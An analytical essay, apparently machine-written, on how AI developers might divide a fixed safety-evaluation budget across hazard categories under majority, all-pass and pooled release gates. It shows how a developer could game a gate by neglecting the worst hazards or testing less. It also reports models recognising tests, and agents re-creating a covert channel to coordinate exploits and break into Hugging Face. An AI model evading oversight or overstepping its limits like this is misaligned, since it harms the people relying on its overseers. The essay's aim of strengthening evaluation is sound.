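# Dividing a fixed evaluation budget across hazard categories when release requires passing most of them

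## Hazard categories, release gates and what testing effort does

AI developers test a new model before release to find out whether it could help someone cause serious harm, for instance by building a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. No developer has enough money, skilled people or time to examine every kind of harm as closely as it might like, so it has to divide its effort. The sensible way to do so depends on how the test results will be used to decide whether to release the model.

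Suppose a developer tests a model for five kinds of harm with a fixed amount of effort, and will release it if at least three tests come out well. The developer could spread the effort evenly, or concentrate on the three tests the model is most likely to pass and neglect the other two. The second approach would satisfy the rule, but it should concern everyone outside the developer. No published safety framework is known to use such a majority rule. The rule is still worth analyzing because it is easy to state and because comparing stricter rules with it shows what they add.

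### The vocabulary of a test

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a hazard as any event or activity that could cause harm. A hazard category is one specific kind of serious harm, such as help with biological weapons or with cyberattacks, that the developer tests separately. A trial is one scored attempt to make the model show the harmful behavior or capability, and the failure rate is the share of trials in which it appears. A model that succeeds in hacking a test server, for example, has failed that trial. For each category the developer sets a threshold, the highest failure rate it will accept, and the category passes if the observed rate is no higher. Since the observed rate is an estimate of the true one, a category can pass by luck.

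The evaluation budget is the fixed total of trials, expert hours, computing and calendar time that the developer can use before release. These resources are hard to convert into one another. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of one large public comparison of AI agents (models that use tools to work through a task in many steps) at about $40,000 for 21,730 runs, or under two dollars a run on average. But the cost of one pass through a set of tasks varied by four orders of magnitude, and running everything eight times for reliability would cost roughly $320,000.

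Some parts of testing cost far more than computing. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that a properly hard cybersecurity test would need unpublished software vulnerabilities, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. Other testers complained to Axios that they had days where they once had weeks, and that they had to share a single connection to the model with a cap on its use. A larger budget does not remove that last constraint unless the developer agrees to lift it. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, allows days for automated comparisons with earlier models and up to a couple of weeks for tests of specific dangerous skills. Simulations of a whole attack with human participants may be too expensive to run for every model.

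### Three release gates

A release gate is the rule that turns category results into a release decision. With *n* categories, a majority gate allows release if at least *k* of them pass, where *k* is more than half of *n*. An all-pass gate allows release only if every category passes. A pooled-score gate combines the failure rates into one weighted average, *w*₁*f*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ, with weights that sum to one, and allows release if the average is low enough to meet a single threshold, regardless of how many categories pass.

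The table gives invented results for two models, each tested with 200 trials per category. The pooled score is the plain average across categories. The threshold is 5% for each category and for the pooled score.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 20% (fail) | 6% (fail) |
| Chemical weapons | 2% (pass) | 6% (fail) |
| Cyberattacks | 6% (fail) | 6% (fail) |
| Manipulation | 3% (pass) | 1% (pass) |
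| Autonomous action | 4% (pass) | 2% (pass) |
| Average failure rate | 7.0% | 4.2% |
| **Majority gate (3 of 5)** | Release | Block |
| **All-pass gate** | Block | Block |
| **Pooled-score gate** | Block | Release |

Model X passes the majority gate even though one in five attempts to extract help with biological weapons succeeded. That gate treats a failure by one percentage point the same as a failure by fifteen. The pooled score reflects the size of a failure, but it lets a good result in one category offset a bad one in another. Model Y exceeds the threshold for both biological and chemical weapons, but its low failure rate on manipulation brings its pooled score down enough to pass. The all-pass gate prevents both kinds of compensation, but it can reject safe models. If a model's true failure rate is 4% in all five categories, it has an 82% chance of passing each category on 200 trials.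 Assuming the results are independent, it passes all five only 37% of the time, but at least three 96% of the time.

A pooled score can also depend on how the developer divides its trials. Suppose the developer adds up all trials and all failures, so that each category's weight is its share of the trials. If it tests Model X with 600 trials on chemical weapons and 100 on each of the other four categories, it should see about 45 failures in 1,000 trials, or 4.5%, at the rates in the table. Model X now passes the pooled gate, although the model has not changed. A pooled score therefore needs weights that do not depend on how the trials are divided.

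### What an hour of testing changes

Evaluation effort has more than one effect, and only one of them is to make a category more likely to pass, as studying does for a student taking an exam.

If testers find a flaw and the developer repairs it, the true failure rate falls and the pass probability (the chance that the category passes) rises. The benefit comes entirely from the repair, so the developer needs time to make one, and it must fix more than the particular cases that testers found. A repair may be too narrow. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, recounts how OpenAI discovered in 2026 that models in training were using shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits. The company patched the immediate vulnerabilities and resumed training. Within days the agents had re-created their communication channel, which they later used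 in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Effort can also go into measuring the failure rate more precisely without changing the model. The standard error of an observed rate *f* over *m* independent trials is √(*f*(1−*f*)/*m*), so halving the error takes four times as many trials. When the true rate is near the threshold, more trials make a safe category considerably more likely to pass and an unsafe one considerably less likely. With a 5% threshold, a model whose true rate is 4% passes 82% of the time on 200 trials and about 99% of the time on 2,000. A model whose true rate is 6% passes about 34% of the time on 200 trials and about 3% of the time on 2,000. More trials don't correct a flawed test, however. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, and repeating a test that the model recognizes only makes a misleading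 estimate more precise.

Testing effort can also go into elicitation, which means bringing out the most a model can do through better prompts, tools, additional training or repeated attempts. More elicitation lowers the probability that a category passes, partly because repeated attempts raise the measured success rate. If a single attempt at a harmful task succeeds 1% of the time and attempts are independent, at least one of ten succeeds 9.6% of the time. That category would pass a 5% threshold if each trial were one attempt, but fail it if each trial were ten.

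The best evidence for the size of this effect comes from cybersecurity. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) varied how many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) an agent could use on each task. About 8% of the tasks in its cyber suite were solved only with an allowance of 10 million tokens or more. When the allowance rose from 2.5 million to 50 million, the length of the tasks that the leading models could complete four times out of five rose from roughly two hours of skilled human work to roughly fourteen. On one simulated network attack, which would take an expert some 20 hours, no model finished with an allowance below 30 million tokens. A developer that stopped at 2.5 million would have recorded a reassuring result that understated what the model could do.

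It is less certain how far this applies to other hazards. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks from software engineering, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity. They allowed far more tokens than usual, let the models resubmit answers, and in one condition told them whether each answer was correct. Resubmission improved results on every set where they studied it, but the benefit of a larger token allowance varied widely. AISI found that every model stopped improving within the usual token budget on a set of medical conversations, and suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. Extra compute doesn't always help agents, however. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites a finding that higher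 reasoning effort reduced accuracy in most runs on the leaderboard it describes. The same budget may therefore reveal much more in the cyber category than in another, and a developer that assumes extra testing helps equally in all five categories will probably misjudge how they compare.

### Benchmarks, red-teaming and capability evaluations

Common testing methods differ in which of these effects they mostly produce. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with standard scoring, and running it more times mainly makes the estimate more precise. In red-teaming, people or automated systems act as adversaries and try to make the model misbehave. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* recommends red-teaming for discovering new risks, which testers can then measure more systematically, so it naturally produces a list of problems to fix. If the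 release date is too close for anyone to fix them, red-teaming only raises the observed failure rate. An hour of red-teaming can therefore raise the probability of passing if it comes early in the schedule, but would lower it at the end.

When a red team finds no flaws, that is weak evidence that the model is safe. Bengio and colleagues observe that red teams with limited access or resources often miss flaws, and that results can vary with the team's composition and instructions, the number of rounds and the tools available to the model.

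Capability evaluations measure what a determined user could get the model to do, and elicitation is the largest factor in them. The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy separates tests of maximal capability from tests of safeguards. Developers usually run the capability tests before adding safeguards, using every available technique. The safeguard tests come afterwards and inform the decision to deploy. A model may fail the first kind and pass the second, so a release gate has to specify which failure rate it uses. It also has to specify the task, because a developer could fail the biological category on a written task but pass it on laboratory work. CSIS cites one study in which nonexperts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with nonexperts who had only the internet. A laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models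 from mid-2025, found no significant effect on completing the multistage work.

Developers must also decide how much elicitation is enough, since there is always another prompt to try. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* recommends matching what realistic adversaries would achieve with their resources, and leaving some margin for techniques that outsiders will discover after release. This is sensible, though the developer still has to judge how good its adversaries are.

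### What the developer is trying to achieve

The best allocation depends on the developer's goal. The developer may want to obtain release, and so maximize the probability that the gate opens. It may want to make the correct decision, keeping down both the chance of releasing an unsafe model and the chance of blocking a safe one, with some weight on each error. Or it may want to reduce expected harm, which is roughly the probability of release multiplied by the sum, over categories, of how often the model would do the harmful thing times how bad the result would be.

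These aims can favor different choices even within a single category. Suppose the threshold is a 5% failure rate, and the developer thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 4% or 6%. With 200 trials the category passes 58% of the time, and 29% of those passes are false, meaning that the true rate is over the threshold. With 2,000 trials it passes 51% of the time, and only about 3% of the passes are false. The additional 1,800 trials are well worth running if the developer wants the correct decision, but if it wants release, they cost money and slightly lower its chances. The aims conflict even more over elicitation, because a developer bent on release does best by putting little effort into it.

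Expected harm gives yet another ordering. If engineers cut Model X's failure rate on biological weapons from 20% to 12%, the category still fails and none of the three gates' decisions change. The majority gate would release Model X either way, but the released model would now give dangerous help with biological weapons two-fifths less often, which is a large gain if they are the worst of the five hazards.

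Companies take some precautions against the pull of the first aim. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, most leading developers keep their assessment teams separate from the teams that build the models. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard under which developers state what results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, how many runs they made, and how they elicited the model's performance. That makes a low-effort test easier for readers of the report to spot. Outside testers are in a weaker position than one might hope. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation organization METR, told Axios that because companies grant access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side."

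### A five-category example

Let a developer face five hazard categories, A to E, with a majority gate at *k* = 3. From earlier models and preliminary tests it estimates these pass probabilities:

| Category | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass probability | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Categories A and B are very likely to pass, E will probably fail, and C and D are uncertain. The expected number of passes is the sum of the five probabilities, 3.15, so release is far from assured. Each probability reflects both uncertainty about the true failure rate and chance variation from the limited number of trials. The simplest version of the example assumes the five results are independent. Real results may well be correlated, since one jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) can work across several categories.

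These five numbers are enough to calculate the chance of release under the majority and all-pass gates. A pooled-score gate requires the failure rates, because a category with a pass probability of 0.20 might have a failure rate just above its threshold or far above it.

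## Where extra effort counts most under each gate

A category's result matters to release only when the other results leave the decision open. In the five-category example, once A, B and C have passed, the majority gate is met whatever happens to D and E, so more work on either can't affect release. The value of effort on a category therefore depends on how often that category decides the outcome and how much the effort changes its probability of passing. Value here means value to a developer that wants release, which is the easiest aim to calculate and also the most likely to misdirect testing.

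### The pivotal probability

Take a category *i* with pass probability *p*ᵢ, and suppose that the results are independent. If *i* passes, the gate opens when at least *k* − 1 of the others pass. If *i* fails, at least *k* of the others must pass. The probability of release, *R*, is therefore

*R* = *p*ᵢ × P(at least *k* − 1 others pass) + (1 − *p*ᵢ) × P(at least *k* others pass).

The two events differ only in the case where exactly *k* − 1 others pass, so the expression simplifies to

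*R* = P(at least *k* others pass) + *p*ᵢ × P(exactly *k* − 1 others pass).

The last factor is the pivotal probability. If the developer raises *p*ᵢ by some amount, *R* rises by that amount times the pivotal probability. Because *R* is linear in each *p*ᵢ, this holds exactly for a change of any size, provided only one category changes. The pivotal probability for category *i* depends only on the other categories.

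Under the majority gate, E's result decides the release only when exactly two of A to D pass. Most likely, A and B pass while C and D fail, which has probability 0.855 × 0.20 = 0.171. One pass from A and B and one from C and D adds 0.14 × 0.50 = 0.070, and C and D passing while A and B fail adds 0.0015. The total is about 0.24. The following table gives the result of the same calculation for every category.

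| | A | B | C | D | E | Release probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass probability | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 | |
| Pivotal, majority gate (3 of 5) | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| Pivotal, all-pass gate | 0.054 | 0.057 | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.257 | 0.051 |

The categories rank in nearly opposite order under the two gates. Under the majority gate, E is the least likely to be decisive, because release usually happens when A and B pass along with one of the others. Under the all-pass gate, E is the most likely to be decisive, because a category is decisive only when the other four all pass, and the four that exclude E are the most likely to do so.

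Reliability engineers call the pivotal probability Birnbaum importance, the chance that a machine will work if a given part works and fail if that part fails. Szajowski and Średnicka (2021), in *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components*, calculate it for three parts with reliabilities of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.96. When the machine needs all three parts, their importances are 0.950, 0.912 and 0.941, so the weakest part matters most. When it needs only one, they are 0.0004, 0.002 and 0.0005, so the strongest part matters most. The all-pass gate is like the machine that needs all three parts. A majority gate lies between the two cases, so the order for A to E is less tidy.

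The Banzhaf index, which political scientists use to measure a voter's power, is the probability that one vote changes the outcome if every other voter is equally likely to vote yes or no. *Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions* (2012) points out that it equals Birnbaum's measure when every part has a reliability of one half. With five categories, the index for each is 6/16, or 0.375, under the majority gate and 1/16 under the all-pass gate. It depends only on the gate's rule, which treats every category alike, so it gives no reason to favor one category over another.

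The preference comes from the estimated pass probabilities, and borrowed assumptions are a poor substitute for them. Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002), in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*, stress that voting power indexes depend on a statistical model of how people vote. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the coin-flip model on American and European elections and rejected it. The model implies that the chance of a decisive vote is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of voters, but in the data it was roughly inversely proportional to the number itself.

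### Weights under a pooled score

Under a pooled-score gate, no category passes or fails by itself, so none can be pivotal. If engineers cut the failure rate in category *i* by δ, the expected score falls by *w*ᵢδ, and the probability of release rises by about *w*ᵢδ times the probability density of the score at the threshold. That density is the same whichever category improved, so only the category's weight and the size of the cut determine which improvement helps most.

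With equal weights, a cut of one percentage point in any category lowers the average by the same amount. But repairs often remove a share of a category's failures, and then effort counts most where the product of weight and failure rate is largest. For Model X, halving the failure rate on biological weapons brings the average down from 7.0% to the 5% threshold, while halving all four of the other rates leaves it at 5.5%. In this case effort counts most on the worst hazard under the pooled gate, which was not true under the majority gate. This is only a result of the arithmetic, so if biological safeguards took much longer to repair than the others, the developer could do better by making many small improvements in milder categories.

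### Three ways in which effort might work

The same amount of effort rarely raises every pass probability equally. Three possible response curves illustrate this, each scaled so that one step of effort raises D's pass probability from 0.50 to 0.55.

Under the first assumption, a step adds five percentage points to any category's chance of passing. This is hard to believe for A, because A would become certain to pass.

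On the second, the gain is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), the slope of the logistic curve, so a step adds 5 points to D, 3.2 to E and about 1 to A. This suits a test in which categories close to an even chance of passing are the easiest to improve.

On the third, a step removes a tenth of the remaining chance of failing, which raises E's chance of passing by 8 points and A's by half a point. This suits a process in which each round of repair removes a fixed share of the remaining possible causes of failure.

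Multiplying each gain by the pivotal probability gives the rise in release probability, in percentage points, from one step spent on one category.

| Gate and response curve | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, equal absolute gains | 2.15 | **2.18** | 2.06 | 1.76 | 1.21 |
| Majority, gains proportional to *p*(1 − *p*) | 0.41 | 0.78 | **1.98** | 1.76 | 0.78 |
| Majority, equal proportional cut in failing | 0.22 | 0.44 | 1.65 | 1.76 | **1.94** |
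| All-pass, equal absolute gains | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.51 | **1.28** |
| All-pass, gains proportional to *p*(1 − *p*) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.51 | **0.82** |
| All-pass, equal proportional cut in failing | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.51 | **2.05** |

Under the all-pass gate, extra effort counts most in category E on all three curves. The release probability is the product of the five pass probabilities, so a gain of Δ in category *i* multiplies it by 1 + Δ/*p*ᵢ. The ratio Δ/*p*ᵢ is proportional to 1/*p*, 1 − *p* and (1 − *p*)/*p* on the three curves, and all three are largest for the weakest category, E. D would overtake E only if a step that added five percentage points to D's pass probability added less than two to E's.

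Under the majority gate, the best category may be B, C or E, depending on the curve. On the first curve, A, B and C are so close that errors in the estimated pass probabilities could easily reorder them. But E goes from clearly last on the first curve to first on the third. A developer with a majority gate therefore has to know how extra effort changes its pass probabilities before it can decide where to put that effort.

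Engineers have names for the products in the table, but use them for somewhat different purposes. *Component Importance Based on Dependence Measures* (Hellmich, 2016) shows that the covariance between a part's working and the whole system's working equals *p*(1 − *p*) times Birnbaum importance. The improvement potential, which is how much the system's reliability would rise if the part became perfect, equals (1 − *p*) times Birnbaum importance. Hellmich recommends covariance for finding the parts whose failure is most closely associated with system failure, and plain Birnbaum importance for deciding where to spend money. The recommendation about spending assumes the first curve, on which money buys the same increase in each part's reliability.

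The realistic curve for a category like E depends on why its pass probability is low. If its failure rate is just above the threshold, a modest repair may bring it below, and the third curve is plausible. If the rate is several times the threshold, the same repair may not improve its chance of passing, and even the second curve is too optimistic.

### Spending more than one step

The pivotal probabilities change as the developer spends, so a large budget need not go where the first step goes. How they change depends on a comparison between pairs. For two categories *i* and *j*, the difference between their pivotal probabilities is

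(*p*ᵢ − *p*ⱼ) × [P(exactly *k* − 1 of the rest pass) − P(exactly *k* − 2 of the rest pass)],

where "the rest" excludes both. The stronger of the two is more often pivotal if the rest are likelier to supply *k* − 1 passes than *k* − 2. For B and E the rest are A, C and D, which supply two passes with probability 0.49 and one with probability 0.215, so B is well ahead. For A and B the rest are C, D and E, which supply one pass more often than two, and that is why B narrowly beats the stronger A.

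Boland and Proschan (1982), in *The Reliability of k out of n Systems*, used this comparison to find that the behavior of such systems changes at (*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1). For a given average pass probability, an uneven set gives a higher chance of success than an even one if all the probabilities lie above this value, and a lower chance if they all lie below it. In one of their examples, a system needs three of its four parts to work, so the dividing value is 2/3. The system has a 90.2% chance of working if the parts have reliabilities of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and an 89.0% chance if all four are at 0.85. Below the dividing value, reliabilities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give a 16.2% chance, and four parts at 0.4 give 17.9%.

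For a three-of-five gate, the dividing value is 0.5. If a developer's categories are all above 0.5 and effort adds the same absolute amount to any of them, the developer should put extra effort into its strongest categories rather than its weaker ones. For the all-pass gate, *k* equals *n* and the dividing value is 1, so evening out the categories always helps. The A to E example has categories on both sides of 0.5, so the theorem does not settle it, but it is easy to calculate directly.

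Suppose the first curve holds and the developer can add 55 percentage points. Under the majority gate, it can raise A by 5, B by 10 and C by 40. All three then pass with certainty, and so does the model, even though D stays at 0.50 and E at 0.20. Under the all-pass gate, that allocation would give only a 10% chance of release. The best use of the 55 points there is to raise C, D and E to about 0.62 each and leave A and B unchanged, which gives a 20% chance. Under the majority gate, this second allocation would give a 90% chance of release. The developer could therefore spread its effort over the weak categories and lower its chance of release by only ten percentage points. That is a moderate reduction, but a developer interested only in release has no reason to accept it.

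The third curve can reverse the advice even when every category is strong. Backing up a part with a spare that works half the time halves the chance of failure, so spares affect reliability in the way this curve describes. *Optimal allocation of active spares in series systems* reports a 1988 theorem by Boland and colleagues that, if all parts and spares are alike, sharing the spares equally is optimal for any system that needs a set number of working parts. Suppose five categories each have a pass probability of 0.7, and the developer can halve a category's chance of failing five times in total. One halving per category gives a 97% chance that at least three pass, but five halvings in one category give only 91%. If only the response curve changes, so that the developer instead has 50 percentage points to add as it likes, concentrating them on two categories gives 95%, slightly better than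 the 94% from an even spread.

### Giving up on the hardest category

On all three curves, the first hour of work does some good, but in practice it often does none. A biological evaluation may need a laboratory and ethical approval before it can produce any results, and a hard cybersecurity test may require the developer to buy unpublished vulnerabilities first. These setup requirements matter more when the developer can pass the gate on other categories instead.

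Suppose the developer has ten units of effort on the third curve. It can split them equally between C and D or put them all into E. In one version E needs no setup, and in the other the first five units go to preparation and don't change the pass probability.

| Use of ten units | Release, majority gate | Release, all-pass gate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 5% |
| C and D equally | 89% | 9% |
| E, no setup cost | 90% | 18% |
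| E, after five units of setup | 85% | 14% |

Under the majority gate, E is slightly the better choice if there is no setup cost, but the developer does better to ignore E once that cost is included. Under the all-pass gate, E remains the better choice even when setup uses half the budget, because the developer can't release without passing E, whatever the other results.

If the developer abandoned category E and it were certain to fail, the majority gate would still open 73% of the time, less than five points below its original figure. If D and E were both certain to fail, A, B and C would all have to pass, which happens 51% of the time. Each abandoned category makes the gate stricter for those that remain, but the developer can neglect up to *n* − *k* whole categories and could still pass, even if those are the most dangerous ones.

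A developer that wanted to support a claim about reliability would divide its tests differently. Bishop and Povyakalo (2022), in *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system*, consider a fixed number of tests, *N*, divided among software components, with no failures seen. If the least-tested set of components whose joint failure would bring the system down has had *N*ₘᵢₙ tests in total, the system's probability of failure is at most ln(1/α)/*N*ₘᵢₙ with confidence 1 − α. For a system that needs two components out of three, an even split gives *N*ₘᵢₙ = 2*N*/3. Testing only two components, just enough to keep the system running, gives *N*ₘᵢₙ = *N*/2, which supports a weaker claim.

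The same reasoning extends to three out of five. With 1,000 failure-free tests and 95% confidence, an even split bounds the failure probability at 0.5%, and testing only three components bounds it at 0.9%. But these figures assume that a working component makes up for a failed one, as a second engine does on an aircraft. Hazard categories don't work that way, because good behavior on cyberattacks doesn't undo help with a biological weapon. If harm in any category counts as a failure, an even split of 200 tests per category gives a bound of 1.5%, and leaving one category untested gives no bound.

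Leaving a category untested can be justified. In another of Bishop and Povyakalo's examples, the optimal plan gives one of five components no tests because that component can contribute to a system failure only together with two others that are already well tested. A developer could similarly defend skipping a hazard category if the harm required capabilities it had tested thoroughly elsewhere, but it would have to show that the harm did depend on those capabilities.

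### When effort lowers the chance of passing

Extra effort can also lower a category's pass probability, and with it the probability of release. Suppose a category passes only if no trial shows the harmful behavior, and the model's true failure rate is 1%. The probability of passing after *m* trials is 0.99ᵐ, which is 61% for 50 trials and 5% for 300. Each additional trial lowers the probability of release by the pivotal probability times the drop in the pass probability, and better elicitation has the same effect. A developer that wanted only release would therefore test as little as the rule allowed.

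Even if someone else fixed the total number of trials, the developer could still choose how to divide them among the categories. Suppose all five categories have a true failure rate of 1% and the developer must run 250 trials. With 50 trials in each category, at least three categories pass about 69% of the time. With 125 in each of two categories and none in the other three, the developer always passes the majority gate, as long as untested categories count as passed. Under the all-pass gate, the division makes no difference in this example, because the chance of seeing no failure in 250 trials is always 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8%. If the failure rates differ, though, the developer can still improve its chances by moving trials into the safest categories.

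Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, give a more general model of the same problem. They arrange tests along a scale of danger and assign each level a sensitivity, the rate at which testing detects that a model has reached it. The estimate of danger is the highest level that any test detects, so it can understate the true level but never overstate it. The chance of failing to notice that a model has crossed a threshold is exp(−*s*), where *s* is the total sensitivity between the threshold and the model's true level. If *s* is 2, testing misses the crossing 14% of the time. If the developer halves the sensitivity, that rises to 37%. Halving it may save little money, and a reader who sees only the reported level of danger couldn't tell whether the developer had done so.

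Whether developers act on this incentive is another matter. Bova and colleagues argue that competition could discourage strong methods as long as evaluation is voluntary, but theirs is a theoretical model and contains no observations of companies that tested less in order to pass. A developer also bears some of the cost if a dangerous model gets out. Suppose that release is worth *V* to it, that releasing an unsafe model would cost it *L*, and that the model is unsafe with probability *u*. If a safe model never fails a trial and an unsafe one fails each trial with probability *f*, the expected payoff from *m* trials in a single category is

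(1 − *u*)*V* + *u*(1 − *f*)ᵐ(*V* − *L*).

More trials raise this only if *L* is greater than *V*. Liability, reputation and conscience all increase *L*. But much of the harm from a biological attack would fall on people with no connection to the developer, so the developer's *L* may be far below the loss to society. The pressure to test lightly is therefore probably strongest for the hazards where testing matters most.

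### Results that move together

So far the results have been independent, but the same safeguards usually cover several categories. Suppose the developer thinks its safeguards are equally likely to be strong or weak. The pass probabilities in the table average to the original ones, and results are independent once the strength of the safeguards is known.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
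| Pass probability, strong safeguards | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Pass probability, weak safeguards | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Pivotal, majority gate | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Pivotal, all-pass gate | 0.085 | 0.088 | 0.109 | 0.127 | 0.308 |

The probability of release falls from 77% to 73% under the majority gate and rises from 5% to 8% under the all-pass gate. On the first response curve, C replaces B as the best category for a step of effort under the majority gate. With strong safeguards, the release already passes that gate 94% of the time, so extra effort matters mostly when safeguards are weak, and then C's result most often decides the outcome. E is still the best category for a step of effort under the all-pass gate.

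Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, study committees whose members all have the same probability *p* of approving. They prove that as correlation rises from zero, unanimous approval becomes more likely, while majority approval becomes less likely if *p* is above one half and more likely if it is below. Near perfect correlation, every rule behaves like a single vote. With five members and *p* = 0.8, the chance of unanimous approval rises from 33% towards 80%, and the chance of majority approval falls from 94% towards 80%. Li and Hai also found substantial correlations in 174,384 votes by 28 language models, at about 0.6 on their scale between open-weight models from different families. Those correlations are between models judging the same item, however, and one model's results across different hazards may be more or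 less correlated.

Voting theorists have an older way to make the point. *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (2023) describes Philip Straffin's models for the two standard power indexes. In the first, which yields the Banzhaf index, voters are independent and each is equally likely to vote either way. In the second, which yields the Shapley–Shubik index, all voters share one unknown probability of voting yes, which may lie anywhere between zero and one. With five hazard categories as the voters, moving from the first model to the second lowers the pivotal probability from 0.375 to 0.2 under the majority gate and raises it from 0.0625 to 0.2 under the all-pass gate. The difference between the gates is therefore much smaller for a developer that is very unsure about its safeguards as a whole.

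A small repair to the common safeguards that raises every category's pass probability by one percentage point increases the chance of release by the sum of the pivotal probabilities, in percentage points. If results are independent, that is about 1.9 points under the majority gate, compared with 0.44 for the same gain in B alone. On the first response curve, then, fixing the common safeguards is worthwhile even if it takes four times as much of the budget as fixing the best single category.

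Correlation between categories can mislead a developer that estimates a category's value from past release decisions. *Voting Power* (2012) defines the Banzhaf index as the chance of winning when a given player votes yes minus the chance when that player votes no. If votes are independent, this equals the probability that the player is pivotal, meaning that their vote decides the outcome. If five categories always passed or failed together, the difference would be 1 for each, but none would ever be pivotal. Similarly, a developer may have released nearly every model that passed the cyber tests without those tests ever deciding the outcome.

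Pairwise correlations don't fully determine how categories combine. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) explains that shared errors usually help when any single failure makes the whole system fail, because the errors fall on the same bad cases, and usually hurt when a system relies on backups. But it also constructs a case in which every pair of errors is positively correlated and the chance of at least one error is 0.96, compared with 0.875 under independence. For trials that are all alike, Zaigraev and Kaniovski (2010) calculate the range of possible values for the chance of at least *k* successes, given the correlations.

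If the developer knows nothing about how the results for A to E are related, the five pass probabilities are compatible with any release probability from 47.5% to 100% under the majority gate, and from zero to 20% under the all-pass gate. The developer may therefore do better to spend some of the evaluation budget on finding out whether one jailbreak works across several categories than on refining the estimate for any one of them.

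## What a passed majority gate proves

When a model passes a majority gate, what people outside the developer can conclude about it depends on how strong the evidence was in each category and on how the gate combined that evidence.

### One category without a failure

Suppose a developer wants 95% confidence that the failure rate in one category is below 1%. If the true rate were exactly 1%, each trial would have a 0.99 chance of showing no failure, and *m* independent trials would have a 0.99ᵐ chance of showing none. The developer needs that chance to be at most 5%:

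0.99ᵐ ≤ 0.05, which gives *m* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

So it needs 299 trials without a failure. A model with a higher failure rate would be even less likely to pass them all. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, *m* trials without a failure put an upper bound of about 3/*m* on the rate.

If the developer runs more trials, it can allow one failure in 473 trials or two in 628 at the same level of confidence, provided it chooses the plan before seeing any results. Allowing no failures requires the fewest trials but rejects many good models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the allowed rate, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials.

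The 95% describes the procedure, not any particular model. A model just over the threshold passes about 5% of the time, but the share of passes that are false depends on how many of the tested models are over the threshold. If nine models in ten had a rate just over 1% and the rest had 0.1%, 38% of the passes would be false.

Even so, this is much stricter than the rule in the earlier examples, where a category passed if its observed failure rate was no higher than the threshold. Under that rule, a model slightly over the threshold passes roughly half the time. A still weaker rule fails a category only if its observed failure rate is statistically significantly above the threshold. With 50 trials and a 1% threshold, that takes at least three failures at the 5% significance level, so a model with a true failure rate of 5% would pass 54% of the time. Under this rule, a developer can make a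 bad model more likely to pass by testing it less.

*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) simulated all three rules for a company that wants to replace a model with an updated version, provided the update is not worse by more than a set tolerance on any "slice" of its work, such as one language or one group of customers. One simulation had 32 slices with 512 test examples each, and the update fell slightly outside the tolerance on one slice. The update was released 99.7% of the time under the rule that looked for significant harm, 41% when the decision used the observed averages, and 2.6% when every slice required positive evidence of safety. A developer that reports only that it "found no significant problems" may therefore have shown very little.

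### Dividing 900 trials

With a budget of 900 trials, a developer can certify three of the five categories at the 1% level, which takes 897 trials. If no failures occur, the developer has met the majority gate but has no evidence about the other two categories. Testing all five to the same standard takes 1,495 trials. The table shows the chance of release if the true failure rate is 0.1% in every category, so each tested category passes with probability 0.999²⁹⁹, or about 0.74. Untested categories count as not passed.

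| Plan | Trials | Release probability |
|---|---|---|
| Test three categories, all three must pass | 897 | 0.41 |
| Test five categories, any three must pass | 1,495 | 0.89 |
| Test five categories, all five must pass | 1,495 | 0.22 |

A developer that wants release has good reason to test all five categories if its budget allows, because it can then fail two and still pass the majority gate. If its budget is too small, it can still get through by testing only three, provided it passes all of them.

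The developer could also spread the 900 trials evenly, with 180 in each category. The chance of seeing no failures is again 0.41, since the failure rates are equal, but a clean result would now support the conclusion that the failure rate in any given category is below about 1.7%. Anyone worried about the worst category should prefer the even split because, with the same number of trials and the same chance of a clean result, it gives a slightly weaker assurance about every category instead of a stronger one about three and none about the others.

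### The gate's own claim

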